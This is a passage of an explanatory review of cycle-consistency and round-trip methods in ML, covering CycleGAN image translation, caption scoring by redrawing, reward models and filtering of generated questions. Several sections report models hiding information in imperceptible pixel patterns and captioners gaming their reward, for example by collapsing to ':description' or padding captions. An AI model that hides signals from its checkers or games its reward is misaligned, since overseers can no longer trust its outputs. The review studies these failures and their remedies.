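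The filter splits an image into components, from smooth to fine, and deletes the finest half. Utz and colleagues applied it only to the images passed to the backward step, so the discriminators still received the full versions. They then tested StarDist on real images. The table gives its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real nuclei that it finds. A detection counts as correct if its overlap with the real nucleus is at least 50% of the area the two cover together, or 75% under the stricter rule.

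| Method | F1, 50% overlap | F1, 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original CycleGAN | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Frequency filter | 74.0 | 67.4 |
| Denoising network | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| Added noise | 50.3 | 44.5 |

These are averages of three runs, and the results with added noise varied so much that their averages mean little. The filter's advantage over the original CycleGAN is clear, especially under the stricter rule. On a second, more uniform set of images, where Utz and colleagues saw less hiding, the filter raised the score by only 2 points under the looser rule and 8.4 under the stricter one.

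With the filter, the generated images still differed from the original outlines, but the rebuilt outlines now differed in the same way, because the backward step had to work from the visible nuclei. This made the reconstruction less exact but more informative, so Utz and colleagues could train StarDist on each image paired with its rebuilt outline. When a translation can't visibly carry all the detail of the input, a near-perfect reconstruction is a reason to suspect that some of the detail is hidden.

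Removing the hidden signal doesn't necessarily make the translation much more accurate. To measure how much CycleGAN relied on hidden detail, Bashkirova and colleagues changed every pixel of a label map to the nearest permitted colour, which erases faint variations, and checked how much worse the rebuilt frame became. Training with noise cut that loss by about two thirds. But average label accuracy across object types rose only from 22.6% to 24.0%, while a model trained on matched pairs reached 40.4%.

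Information can also move from the faint pattern into the visible colours. Another of their defences used an extra discriminator that compared each original with its reconstruction. With this defence, the system met a white and green truck, unlike any in its training data. It labelled the white part as building and the green part as vegetation, then rebuilt something that looked roughly like the truck. Anyone could see these labels, and they were still false. No filter for fine detail would remove a private code of this kind. (For text, the nearest equivalent of adding noise is rewording the message, a test that matters again for explanations of a model's internal states.)

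### Asking for less, or providing a separate channel

One alternative is to require exact reconstruction only when the intermediate image can hold all the information in the input. *An Asymmetric Cycle-Consistency Loss for Dealing with Many-to-One Mappings in Image Translation* (2020) does this for thigh scans by dropping one half of the cycle loss. For photographs and maps, this would mean keeping the loss for translating a map to a photograph and back, and dropping the loss for the cycle that starts from a photograph. Dropping half of the loss may also harm training. When Zhu and colleagues used a cycle loss in only one direction, training often became unstable, and the generator whose loss they had removed tended to produce the same output for every input.

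Another approach is to store the missing information separately. Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map image, alongside red, green and blue, so that F would not need to hide anything in the visible colours. *Augmented CycleGAN* (Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to photographs and line drawings of shoes. It produces a drawing and a separate code for whatever the drawing leaves out, such as the shoe's colour.

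They compared it with a version that received random codes instead, meant to vary the shoes it drew. This version produced varied shoes from real line drawings. But when it was given a drawing it had made itself from a photograph, it produced the same shoe whatever the code, because the drawing already contained the colour in hidden form. Comparing how the backward step handles real and generated messages is therefore a useful test for a hidden signal, even when we don't know where the signal is.

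Maps also contain things that photographs lack, such as place names, so translating a map into a photograph and back may also need a hidden signal. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *StegoGAN* that CycleGAN can turn a map into an ordinary-looking satellite image and then restore the correct town names from it. When it turns a real satellite image into a map, it invents names, because the discriminator was trained on real maps, which have them. The same process can cause more serious errors, such as adding a tumour to a scan of a healthy brain.

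StegoGAN handles such content separately. When it turns a map into a photograph, a small network marks the features that have no counterpart in photographs. The system leaves these out of the photograph and passes them directly to the step that rebuilds the map. It also adds noise to the photograph, which destroys any information hidden there. When it trains in the other direction, from photograph to map, the system supplies the set-aside features from a real map, which makes the generator less likely to add false ones. After training, it translates photographs without these added features.

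Wu and colleagues tested StegoGAN on turning French aerial photographs into maps, where only the training maps had place names. The share of pixels whose colour closely matched the real map rose from 57.6% with CycleGAN to 74.8% with StegoGAN. In a test with roads, StegoGAN added no false highways, even when most of its training maps contained highways. On scans of healthy brains, the number of pixels that a tumour detector wrongly flagged fell from 21.9 to 1.1 per 10,000.

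A separate channel makes exact reconstruction a reasonable goal again, but the score now covers the picture and the channel together, so a system could send everything through the channel and ignore the picture. StegoGAN therefore penalises heavy use of the channel, and when Wu and colleagues removed the penalty, its maps became much less realistic. The penalty's strength has to be tuned. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that what counts as having no counterpart is partly subjective. Depending on where in the network they made the split, StegoGAN sometimes treated rivers and highways as content that photographs don't show. Someone still has to decide what the picture should convey, because the reconstruction error doesn't determine it.

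## Judging a caption by redrawing the image

A good caption gives someone who hasn't seen a picture a fair idea of what it shows. Researchers test this without a human reader by giving the caption to a text-to-image model and scoring how closely the generated image matches the original. If a photograph of a dog on a beach is captioned "a cat on a beach", the generated image will show a cat and the score will fall.

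Comparing two pictures is easier than judging how well a text fits a picture. A caption also has no faint pixels that could carry a hidden signal. But a few dozen words can't describe everything in a photograph, so even an excellent caption produces a drawing that differs from the original. The similarity score is therefore better for comparing captions of the same picture than for grading a single caption.

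In 2019, Hagiwara and colleagues trained a captioning network with this kind of cycle loss. Ready-made text-to-image models have since become good enough to serve as the backward step.

### Ranking captions by their drawings

Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, used redrawing to produce training data that would otherwise require human judgements. They had 11 captioning models describe about 7,600 photographs. To supply bad examples, they included some older models that wrote short captions or invented objects. They limited captions to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), the most that Stable Diffusion 3 could take, and used that model to draw a picture from each caption. They then compared each drawing with the original photograph using DreamSim, a measure designed to match human judgements of visual similarity.

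For a photograph x and two captions y₁ and y₂, the ranking rule is

prefer y₁ to y₂ if sim(x, B(y₁)) > sim(x, B(y₂))

where B is the drawing model. Pairs with nearly equal scores say little about which caption is better, so Bahng and colleagues discarded them. They collected 398,000 pairs of captions in this way. They also collected 468,000 pairs of pictures by running the round trip in the other direction, starting from a text and preferring the picture whose new description was closer to that text. Together these make 866,000 comparison pairs.

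They then trained a reward model, a fairly small network that takes a picture and a caption and returns a number, r. For caption pairs, training reduces

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred caption) − r(x, rejected caption) )

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred caption gets a much higher number than the rejected one. Once trained, the reward model scores a caption without drawing anything, which is much faster.

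To test it, they used detailed captions that three AI models had scored for accuracy and coverage. The table shows how often each method ranked two captions in the same order as those scores. If there were no ties, guessing would order about half the pairs correctly.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a text fits a picture | 51.7% |
| Best of three reward models trained on human preferences between pictures | 54.3% |
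| Raw round-trip score | 56.5% |
| New reward model, trained on caption pairs only | 58.0% |
| New reward model, trained on all pairs | 60.5% |

The redrawing methods scored highest, but all the figures are modest, and they measure agreement with other AI models. Agreement with people was somewhat higher. In a sample of 1,000 human choices between detailed captions, the raw score matched 58.6% of the choices, GPT-4o 61.3%, and the reward model trained on all pairs 66.5%.

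Bahng and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of 250 captions for each picture. This improved the overall quality of detailed captions more than any rival method did. The reward model chose captions that covered more of the picture but were less accurate than those chosen by VQAScore, which uses a vision model to check whether the picture shows what the text describes.

### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

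Chance may partly explain why the reward model did better than the scores it learned from. A text-to-image model starts each drawing from random noise, so the same caption gives a different picture each time, and a good caption may lose because of one unlucky drawing. To reduce this effect, Bahng and colleagues made several drawings per caption and averaged their similarity scores. Averaging helped, but the gains levelled off at about five drawings, and the averaged scores still did much worse than the reward model. Most of the remaining error must therefore come from something that stays the same from one drawing to the next.

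In one of their examples, the text was "a red bird is next to a blue berry", and the choice was between a picture of a red bird and a picture of a blue one. The drawing matched the text, but its typical composition, with the bird in the centre, happened to resemble the picture of the blue bird. The raw score therefore favoured the wrong picture, while the reward model chose the right one. More drawings with the same composition wouldn't have corrected the raw score.

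The reward model probably does better because it learns from thousands of photographs. A bias in the drawing model may favour the wrong caption for one photograph and the right one for another, so some of these errors cancel out over many photographs. Two other results fit this explanation. When Bahng and colleagues trained the caption-only reward model on 1,000 photographs instead of 7,600, its agreement fell from 58.0% to 52.9%, below that of the raw score. When they trained it to predict the exact similarity instead of the order of two captions, its agreement fell to 41.9%, which suggests that the exact values are much less reliable than the order.

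But some of the reward model's advantage may come from the network it started from, which had already learned to match pictures with text. Learning from many pictures also can't remove an error that affects all of them in the same way, such as one caused by a similarity measure that neglects backgrounds.

### What the comparison misses

Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog on a beach, with two small boats on the horizon. One caption mentions two boats and another mentions five. Suppose also that the similarity measure gives 70% of its weight to the main object, 30% to the overall colours, and none to small things in the background. If both drawings match the dog at 0.9 and the colours at 0.8, both captions score

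0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87

The caption is wrong about the three extra boats, but the error doesn't lower its score. These weights are invented, but Bahng and colleagues note that DreamSim often favours pictures with similar foregrounds over pictures with similar backgrounds.

A true detail can also go unrewarded. Take a photograph of a bakery with a small sign that reads "Closed Tuesdays". If the drawing model can't write legible small letters, quoting the sign earns nothing. It may even lower the score. Suppose the model gets the lettering right 10% of the time, which raises the similarity by 0.05, and otherwise draws a smudge that lowers it by 0.01. The expected effect of quoting the sign is

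0.1 × 0.05 − 0.9 × 0.01 = −0.004

A captioning model trained on this score would learn to leave the sign out. Similarly, in Bahng and colleagues' data, "a crowded street with neon lights" ranked above a much longer caption that quoted the words on an illuminated sign.

A more elaborate similarity measure can catch some of these errors. Cui, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation*, propose CAMScore, which compares the pixels and overall content of the photograph and the drawing. It also runs an object detector on both pictures, pairs up the objects, and deducts points for objects that are missing, in the wrong place or at the wrong depth. A small network trained on human ratings of captions combines these results into one score.

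On a standard set of expert ratings, CAMScore had a rank correlation of 0.556 with the experts, compared with 0.543 for the best earlier method that needed no reference captions and 0.512 for CLIPScore. Removing the comparison of overall content lowered the correlation most, to 0.435. Removing the object comparison lowered it to 0.514, and removing the pixel comparison lowered it to 0.541. CAMScore's lead over earlier methods is small, and some of it may come from the human ratings used in training rather than from redrawing.

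CAMScore also inherits the weaknesses of its parts. For a picture of hand-drawn sweets, people rated the caption "A doodle of various sweets" 0.89 and "A photo of various sweets" 0.42. CAMScore gave them 0.52 and 0.58, ranking the worse caption higher, because the object detector didn't work on a doodle.

### Training against a frozen drawing model

Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026), in *CycleCap*, use the redrawing score directly as a training reward. Their captioning model writes eight captions for each of about 83,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Stable Diffusion 3 draws a picture from each caption, and DreamSim compares it with the photograph to give a reward R. Each caption's advantage is its reward relative to the other seven:

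A = (R − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes captions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for straying far from the original model. It changes only the captioning model and leaves the drawing model frozen. Krestenitis and colleagues also fix the random starting point for each photograph, so that chance differences in the drawing have less effect on the reward.

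The table shows results for Qwen2-VL-7B, the largest of the four trained models. CompreCap and CAPability measure how fully and accurately captions describe a picture. CapsBench checks whether a caption contains the answers to questions about the picture. The first three scores are out of 100. MMHal scores answers to questions about pictures from 0 to 6, with low marks for invented content.

| Training | CompreCap | CAPability | CapsBench | MMHal |
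|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 3.85 |
| Bahng and colleagues' caption pairs | 62.0 | 70.6 | 74.3 | 3.95 |
| CycleCap | 63.1 | 73.0 | 76.4 | 4.02 |

The three smaller models also improved slightly on all four tests, though the differences on MMHal mean little because it has only 96 pictures.

Freezing the drawing model prevents the two models from developing a private code like the one CycleGAN's two generators developed. If the captioning model started writing "blue" for red objects, the drawing model would still draw blue objects, and the reward would fall.

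But the captioning model can still learn to exploit the drawing model's quirks, as an adversarial attack does. If Stable Diffusion 3 drew a more convincing wren from the word "sparrow" than from the word "wren", training would reward the wrong name. Redrawing the images from their captions with a different model can help detect this problem. Krestenitis and colleagues did this for some sample pictures, using a drawing model that wasn't used in training, and the results were still closer to the originals than those from rival methods' captions. The captioning model therefore probably doesn't depend strongly on one drawing model, although a few examples can't rule out subtler dependence.

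Freezing also doesn't discourage words that have no effect on the drawing. One of their sample captions ends by saying that a snorkeller "adds a human element to the scene". The reward can't penalise a remark like this, or a false claim about the snorkeller's nationality, unless the words change the picture.

The choice of similarity measure also matters. Training with DreamSim improved the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL on both CapsBench and MMHal. When Krestenitis and colleagues replaced DreamSim with LPIPS, which mainly compares visual structure, training lowered the same model's scores from 69.7 to 64.1 on CapsBench and from 3.63 to 3.49 on MMHal.

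### Asking questions instead of redrawing

A caption that quotes the bakery's sign is useful because it lets a reader answer the question "On which day is the bakery closed?" *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training reward. A captioning model describes a picture, and a text-only model answers multiple-choice questions about the picture from the caption alone. The captioning model's reward is the share of questions the text-only model gets right. A larger model wrote the questions, and Xing and colleagues kept only those that a model answered correctly with the picture and incorrectly without it.

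Answering questions from a caption is only part of a round trip, because it recovers facts about the picture rather than the picture itself. But it doesn't require a model that can draw everything worth describing, which is a great advantage with charts and documents. Xing and colleagues tested captions by having a text-only model answer questions from them on 11 benchmarks. With captions from a 3-billion-parameter model, it got 39.9% right on average. Training the captioning model raised this to 48.3%, the same as with captions from a 72-billion-parameter model. On infographics, the score rose from 40.2% to 64.8%.

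The test closely resembles the training, and the model that answered the questions was a version of the one used in training. Training a different model on the captions gives better evidence that they help other readers. Xing and colleagues trained a vision model built on InternLM, a different family of language models, on a million of the new captions. It averaged 59.6% on 12 tests, compared with 57.4% after training on the best rival set of captions. The two sets described different pictures, but in a separate experiment with another model, the new captions still led by at least two points when the pictures were the same.

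Even one question per picture produced most of the improvement. The captioning model doesn't see the question before it writes, so it does best by describing anything a question might be about.

Xing and colleagues also tried using an AI judge to score the captions directly. One judge favoured short captions, and the captioning model eventually wrote nothing but ":description". Another favoured long ones, and the model padded its captions with irrelevant text. Questions with fixed answers are harder to exploit in these ways.

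### Complete captions and correct captions

A false claim still costs nothing if no question depends on it. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, show what can happen when training rewards only the answers. Late in training the reward kept rising while the captions became markedly less accurate. They define two measures of quality:

completeness = true facts stated in the caption / all facts in the picture

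correctness = true facts stated in the caption / all claims in the caption

Suppose a picture contains ten facts. A cautious caption makes six claims, all true, so it is 60% complete and 100% correct. A bolder caption makes twelve claims, nine of them true, so it is 90% complete but only 75% correct. A reward based on questions about the picture is higher for the bolder caption, because that caption answers more of them.

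Tang and colleagues therefore reward both completeness and correctness. They assess completeness with questions, as Xing and colleagues do, but have several models write the questions so that they cover more of the picture. They assess correctness by breaking the caption into short claims and having a vision model check each claim against the picture. The table shows the results of training a 2-billion-parameter model with each reward alone and with both.

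| Reward | Completeness, charts | Correctness, charts | Completeness, pictures of text | Correctness, pictures of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

On pictures of text, rewarding correctness alone made the captions slightly more accurate but much less complete. On charts, however, either reward alone improved both measures. The correctness reward also has a weakness, because the model that checked the claims was the same one the captioning model started from. If the captioning model misreads a sign, the checker may well misread it too.

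*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) offers a way to control the balance. Its judge, the strong vision model Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, compares the new caption with another caption of the same picture. It lists their differences, checks each against the picture, and rates how serious any error is. The judge uses the other caption only to decide what to check, and may find that caption wrong.

The researchers then varied how heavily the reward penalised serious errors and tested the resulting models on 160 pictures. With equal penalties for all errors, captions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts. With the heaviest penalties for serious errors, they averaged 1.32 false claims and 0.92 missing facts. The heaviest penalties may suit someone who uses captions as evidence, but someone who uses them to search a photo library may prefer more detail.

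When the judge instead gave each caption one overall score, the captioning model reduced its false claims largely by writing less. Its average on the captioning benchmark CAPability fell from 69.5 to 65.8 when the judge had only the picture. Training on the differences between captions, with the version of the reward that also counts the other caption's errors, raised the average to 71.5.

The extra caption also seems to help the judge find mistakes. In a test of one set of captions, the judge found 1.52 false claims per caption when it had a human-written caption for comparison, and 0.97 when it had only the picture. In a separate check, human experts agreed with 87% of the judge's labels, so false alarms probably don't explain the whole difference. An AI judge that checks a caption against the picture alone may therefore miss many errors.

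### Going round again and again

A small loss in one round trip can become a large one when each trip starts from the output of the last. Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, started with 60 photographs of people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples and fire hydrants. GPT-4o described each photograph, DALL-E 3 drew a picture from the description, GPT-4o described the drawing, and so on for 40 generations of pictures.

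The original subject still appeared in 68.3% of the pictures after 10 rounds and in 40% after 39. One series began with a child holding a frisbee on a beach. The child was gone by the fifth round, and by the nineteenth the picture showed robed figures beneath a glowing pattern in space. Both models are old, and newer ones may drift more slowly.

Similarity scores didn't always show what was lost. The toilet series looked the most stable from one picture to the next, yet only 51% of its pictures contained a toilet. The loop tended to keep the bathroom and drop the toilet. Both steps contributed to the drift, but drawing seemed to lose slightly more than describing. On a measure of how well a text and a picture match, descriptions scored 0.46 against their source pictures, while drawings scored 0.40 against their source descriptions.

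Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, ran similar loops starting from text, using the same pair of models. When the text named a single thing, after five rounds it had disappeared or turned into something else in 26.4% of cases. When the text named two things, such as a cow and a can of Coke, at least one was lost or changed for 246 of 400 pairs. The models tended to replace unusual combinations with ones they associated more strongly. Systems from three companies tended to have trouble with the same pairs, with correlations of about 0.5, so redrawing a caption with another company's model is a less independent check than it might seem.

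*Learning How to Ask* (Diesendruck, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains why a loop that starts from text is less stable than one that starts from a picture. Its method compares each round's result with the original input and adds a hint to correct the next round. When the loop started with the words "a happy day", the pictures gradually changed from a wedding photoshoot to a walk in a garden. Every picture fitted the original words, so the comparison showed no error to correct. When the loop started with a picture, the original specified many more details, and the results stayed close to it even over 20 rounds.

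Conde and colleagues' loops also started from pictures but still drifted, because nothing in them compared later pictures with the original. The drawing model received only the description, as it would in a loop that starts from text. A long description of a photograph rules out more pictures than "a happy day" does, but any detail it omits is lost unless the drawing model happens to draw it.

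## Asking a question that leads back to the answer

A round trip can test a question written by a model. One model takes an answer, such as a date in an encyclopaedia article, and writes a question for it. Another model reads the article and answers the question. If it gives the same date, the question probably makes sense. Researchers mostly use this check to select training data, because models can write millions of questions but many are bad.

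Here the message is the question, but the backward step also receives the article, which makes guessing easier than in translation. If an article contains only one date, almost any question that begins with "when" will lead back to that date.

### Filtering machine-written questions

Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, used the check to produce practice material for question-answering systems. Their procedure has four steps:

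1. A first model reads a passage about baseball and picks a phrase that could answer a question, such as "1903".
2. A second model reads the passage and the phrase, and writes "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
3. A third model reads the passage and the question, but not the chosen phrase, and finds an answer.
4. If that answer is also "1903", the passage, question and answer go into the training data. Otherwise the program discards them.

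They trained the three models separately on questions and answers from people. They did this once with SQuAD2, a set of questions people wrote about Wikipedia passages, and once with Natural Questions, a set of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. Each trio of models then wrote one question for each of 8 million passages. About 5.6 million of the 16 million questions, or 35%, passed the check.

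Training on these questions before the human ones improved the final system. On SQuAD2, the share of answers that exactly matched a human answer rose from 78.7% to 80.1% with SQuAD2-style questions, and to 81.2% with both kinds. On Natural Questions, the score for short answers, which penalises both wrong and missing answers, rose from 52.1 to 53.9 out of 100. Filtered questions also gave better results than the same number of unfiltered ones, which suggests that extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

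Alberti and colleagues then read some of the questions themselves. Of 46 that had passed, 39% were correct, and of 44 that had failed, 16% were. Combined with the 35% pass rate, these small samples suggest that roughly 24% of all the questions were correct (0.35 × 0.39 + 0.65 × 0.16), and that the check passed about 57% of the correct questions and 28% of the incorrect ones. A pass was therefore weak evidence that a question was correct, and the check discarded over two fifths of the correct questions.

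### What the filter throws away

In *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020) measured how much those losses hurt performance. They used half the passages in SQuAD1.1, an earlier version of the dataset, to train models that choose answers, write questions and filter them. They then used these models to produce questions about the other half, and trained a new system only on those questions. The table gives the system's exact-match score when built on a newer model and on BERT-Large, an older one that needs more training data.

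| Who chose the answers | Filter | Questions | Newer model | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | None | 229,297 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| A model | Round trip | 93,866 | 86.3 | 84.1 |
| A model | Round trip, two questions per answer | 184,992 | 87.1 | 85.2 |
| People | None | 42,472 | 83.4 | 79.0 |
| People | Round trip | 24,310 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
| People | Round trip, two questions per answer | 47,772 | 85.6 | 81.7 |

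When a model chose the answers, filtering raised the newer model's score by 7.2 points, to the same level as training on human-written questions. The gain was presumably large because many of the chosen answers were poor, which gave the filter many bad questions to remove. When people chose the answers, the filter removed 43% of the questions, but it raised the newer model's score by only 0.6 points and lowered BERT-Large's by 2.5.

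The remedy was to write two questions for each answer and filter them separately, keeping both if both passed. A good answer can then be kept even if one of its questions fails. If the two questions passed independently, the share of answers left without a question would fall from 43% to about 18% (0.43²). The real figure is probably higher, because some answers are hard to write questions for. The method also doubles the number of questions, so the gains in the table may come partly from the extra data.

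A failed round trip may also mean that the reader couldn't answer a good question. When Puri and colleagues replaced their 345-million-parameter filter with one of 1.2 billion parameters, the number of passing questions for human-chosen answers rose from 34,341 to 47,772. The system trained on the larger set scored 1.4 points higher, so the extra questions were apparently worth keeping.

### A filter that learns from the data it filters

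These filters learned question answering from human examples, which may not exist for a new task. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *PROMPTAGATOR*, faced this problem when training search systems for 11 collections with very different purposes, such as finding the best counter-argument to an argument. For each collection, they showed a large language model at most eight examples and had it write search queries for up to a million documents.

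They first trained a small search system on all the generated queries, good and bad. They then ran each query through it and kept only the queries whose source document ranked first. They continued training on those queries. Filtering raised the average score by 2.5 points on a 100-point measure of ranking quality and improved results on 8 of the 11 collections.

A system trained on bad queries can still identify them, probably because the good queries have something in common while most of the bad ones are bad in different ways. A small system trained on many pairs learns the general relation between queries and documents but can't memorise every exception. Dai and colleagues read the rejected queries and found that most were either so general that they fitted many documents or contained invented details unrelated to the source. Neither kind does much to help a search system rank the original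 document first.

The filter also rejected some good queries because the first system ranked another document higher. Filtering made the results worse on NFCorpus and SciFact, the two collections with the fewest generated queries. Dai and colleagues suspect that further training on so few examples led to overfitting, in which a system fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

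This kind of filter can't remove a mistake that the language model makes consistently when it writes queries. If the model always misread a certain medical abbreviation, the search system would learn the misreading and pass the queries that contained it.

### When both steps share a mistake

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that the capital of Switzerland is Zurich rather than Bern. Given the answer "Zurich", it writes "What is the capital of Switzerland?" Given that question later, with no article to consult, it answers "Zurich". The answers match, so the pair passes even though it is wrong.

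A different reader would help more if it shared fewer of the writer's false beliefs. Suppose 10% of the writer's pairs rest on a false belief, and the new reader answers 90% of the valid questions correctly. If it shares 5% of the false beliefs, 81% of all pairs are correct and pass, and 0.5% are false and pass, so 0.6% of the pairs that pass are false. If it shares half of the false beliefs, that figure rises to 5.8%. If the same model writes and answers the questions and always repeats itself, at least 10% of the pairs that pass are false.

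Samuel, Aynaou and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, had GPT-4 write passages, questions and answers in the style of a small dataset, then answer its own questions again. They kept the pairs whose answers matched. On questions about COVID-19, this filtering raised the exact-match score from 30.8 to 31.9 when GPT-4 had one example to imitate, but lowered it from 31.2 to 30.8 when it had two. On questions about policy documents, filtering lowered the score in both cases. The filter was clearly much less useful than in Puri and colleagues' experiments, though the loss of data may explain this as well as shared mistakes do.

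Some mistakes show up when a model answers its own question. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave 16 models an answer with no passage, had each write a question to match, and then had it answer that question. Given "488", GPT-4 wrote a question about the sum of the first eight prime numbers, then correctly answered 77. Given "127 countries", Claude 3 Opus wrote one about the number of United Nations members without a Security Council veto, then correctly answered 188. Each model could answer its question but had failed to use the same knowledge to write one that fitted the original number.

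Balepur and colleagues also looked for cases in which a wrong question and a wrong answer cancelled out and returned the original. They describe these as rare, but they relied on GPT-4o to judge whether the questions were valid. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 90% of the time, but if it made the same factual error as the model under test, it would have counted that error as a success. The models could also copy the answer into the question. Given "150 people", a model might ask "How many of the 150 people attended the conference", so the researchers forbade questions that contained the answer.

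Newer models still repeat their mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when a model gives the same wrong answer in its main response and in 15 more random samples. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, looked for stable errors in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by varying finance questions, for example by rewording them, reordering the options or translating them. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across the variants. In over three quarters of those, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

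Consistency was still informative, since keeping only the highly consistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Adding the other company's model would have helped less than one might hope, because both models were consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared test items, about 3.5 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Some of that overlap must come from questions that are generally hard, but a second model will miss those errors whatever their cause.

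### Models that agree with themselves

Many AI systems now review their own work, for instance when a coding agent checks its own changes. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested how often a model's review agrees with what it was trying to produce. In each test, the model first tries to produce something with a required property, then judges whether the result has it.

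One of their 12 tests is almost exactly the round trip from answer to question and back. The model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes correct, then solves the new question. In other tests, the model must give an answer with a deliberately flawed explanation, or an example of a concept with a list of its attributes. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then denied that the line had all these attributes.

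Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 3,951 tests on 10 models, covering 491 concepts. Since a model can agree with itself by luck, they corrected each score for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement is rescaled so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no test, for example, 75% agreement becomes (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Averaged over the models, scores on the six tests on examples and attributes ranged from 0.60 to 0.91.

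They then took a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed and measured how often each model repeated the mistakes connected with each concept. Models with higher self-agreement repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on ordinary medical questions. The estimated coefficient was 1.116, so an increase of 0.1 in corrected agreement went with about 12% higher odds of a mistake.

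This doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. The relationship holds between models, and there were only ten. Within a single model, the coefficient fell to 0.147, with a standard error of 0.334, so a model's agreement on a concept didn't reliably predict its mistakes on that concept. Much of the effect also depended on one test, in which the model writes a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then assesses it. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge another possibility they haven't ruled out, which is that a model that tends to approve of whatever it reads could both score well on agreement and accept bad medical advice. Still, their results are a good reason not to choose a model for its self-agreement alone.

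### Training on questions about pictures

*Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used a round trip to make a system less sensitive to the wording of questions. The system answered a question about a picture, a second network wrote a new question from the answer and the picture, and the system then answered the new question. Training rewarded a correct first answer, a new question close to the original, and a second answer that matched the correct one. An answer such as "yes" carries little information about the question, so the question writer also received the system's confidence in every possible answer and the parts of the picture it had used.

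They worried that if the two networks trained together from the start, both could produce bad outputs that happened to fit each other, so they switched on the last reward only after 5,500 training steps. They also kept only the new questions that the system already answered correctly or that closely resembled the original. For Pythia, a leading system of the time, training on all the new questions cut accuracy from 68.4% to 63.8%, while training on the filtered ones raised it to 68.9%.

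The improvement was larger on the problem the researchers had set out to solve, which was answering consistently when a question is reworded. They collected three human rewordings for each of about 40,000 questions and counted how often a system answered all four versions correctly. Pythia's score rose from 39.5% to 44.3%. This is better evidence than the training reward because people wrote the rewordings and the system never trained on them.

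### Switching between picture and text

A model may read a web page correctly from its HTML code and misread a screenshot of the same page. *R-C2* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns such disagreements into a training signal. The method starts with a candidate answer. The model reads the page in one form, say the HTML, and writes a question that would lead to that answer. It then answers the question from the screenshot. The reward is 1 if the new answer matches the candidate and 0 otherwise. The model can use either form for each step, which gives four possible round trips.

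The model writes all the questions before this training starts, and the reward changes only how it answers them. This guards against a private code, as freezing the drawing model does in caption training.

Across seven datasets, the method raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 65.5% to 70.3% on text and from 76.7% to 79.5% on images. Training the model towards its own most common answer, pooled over both forms, raised accuracy to 68.8% on text and 77.7% on images. With a newer 8-billion-parameter model, the method beat this voting approach by only 0.6 points on text and 0.4 on images.

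The comparison with voting also depends on where the candidate answers come from. On A-OKVQA, a set of common-sense questions about photographs, the reported scores of 75.2% on text and 88.8% on images came from starting with the dataset's correct answers. When the model started with its own answers, the scores fell to 71.6% and 87.3%, slightly below those from voting. On shopping web pages, the model's own answers worked about as well as the correct ones.

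The researchers also compared round trips that stay in one form, text or image, with those that switch between the two. The table shows results for the smaller model on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Agreement is how often the model gives the same answer from the text as from the image.

| Round trips in training | Text accuracy | Image accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 76.0 | 74.9 |
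| Same form | 74.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| Switched form | 75.8 | 80.1 | 83.1 |
| Both | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.9 |

Most of the improvement came from round trips that stayed in one form. Compared with these, switching forms raised agreement by about two points and improved accuracy on text, but lowered accuracy on images by nearly as much. Using all four round trips worked best, perhaps because one kind of trip sometimes catches mistakes that another misses.

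Switching between image and text should make the two steps' errors more independent when those errors come from misreading the input. A price blurred in a screenshot is clear in the HTML. But if the model has wrongly learned that Zurich is the capital of Switzerland, it will make that error in both forms. Many datasets also contain only images, so Zhang and colleagues had the model write the text version itself. If it misreads a bar in a chart as 50 when the value is 30, it will write 50 in the text too, and the two forms will agree on the wrong number.

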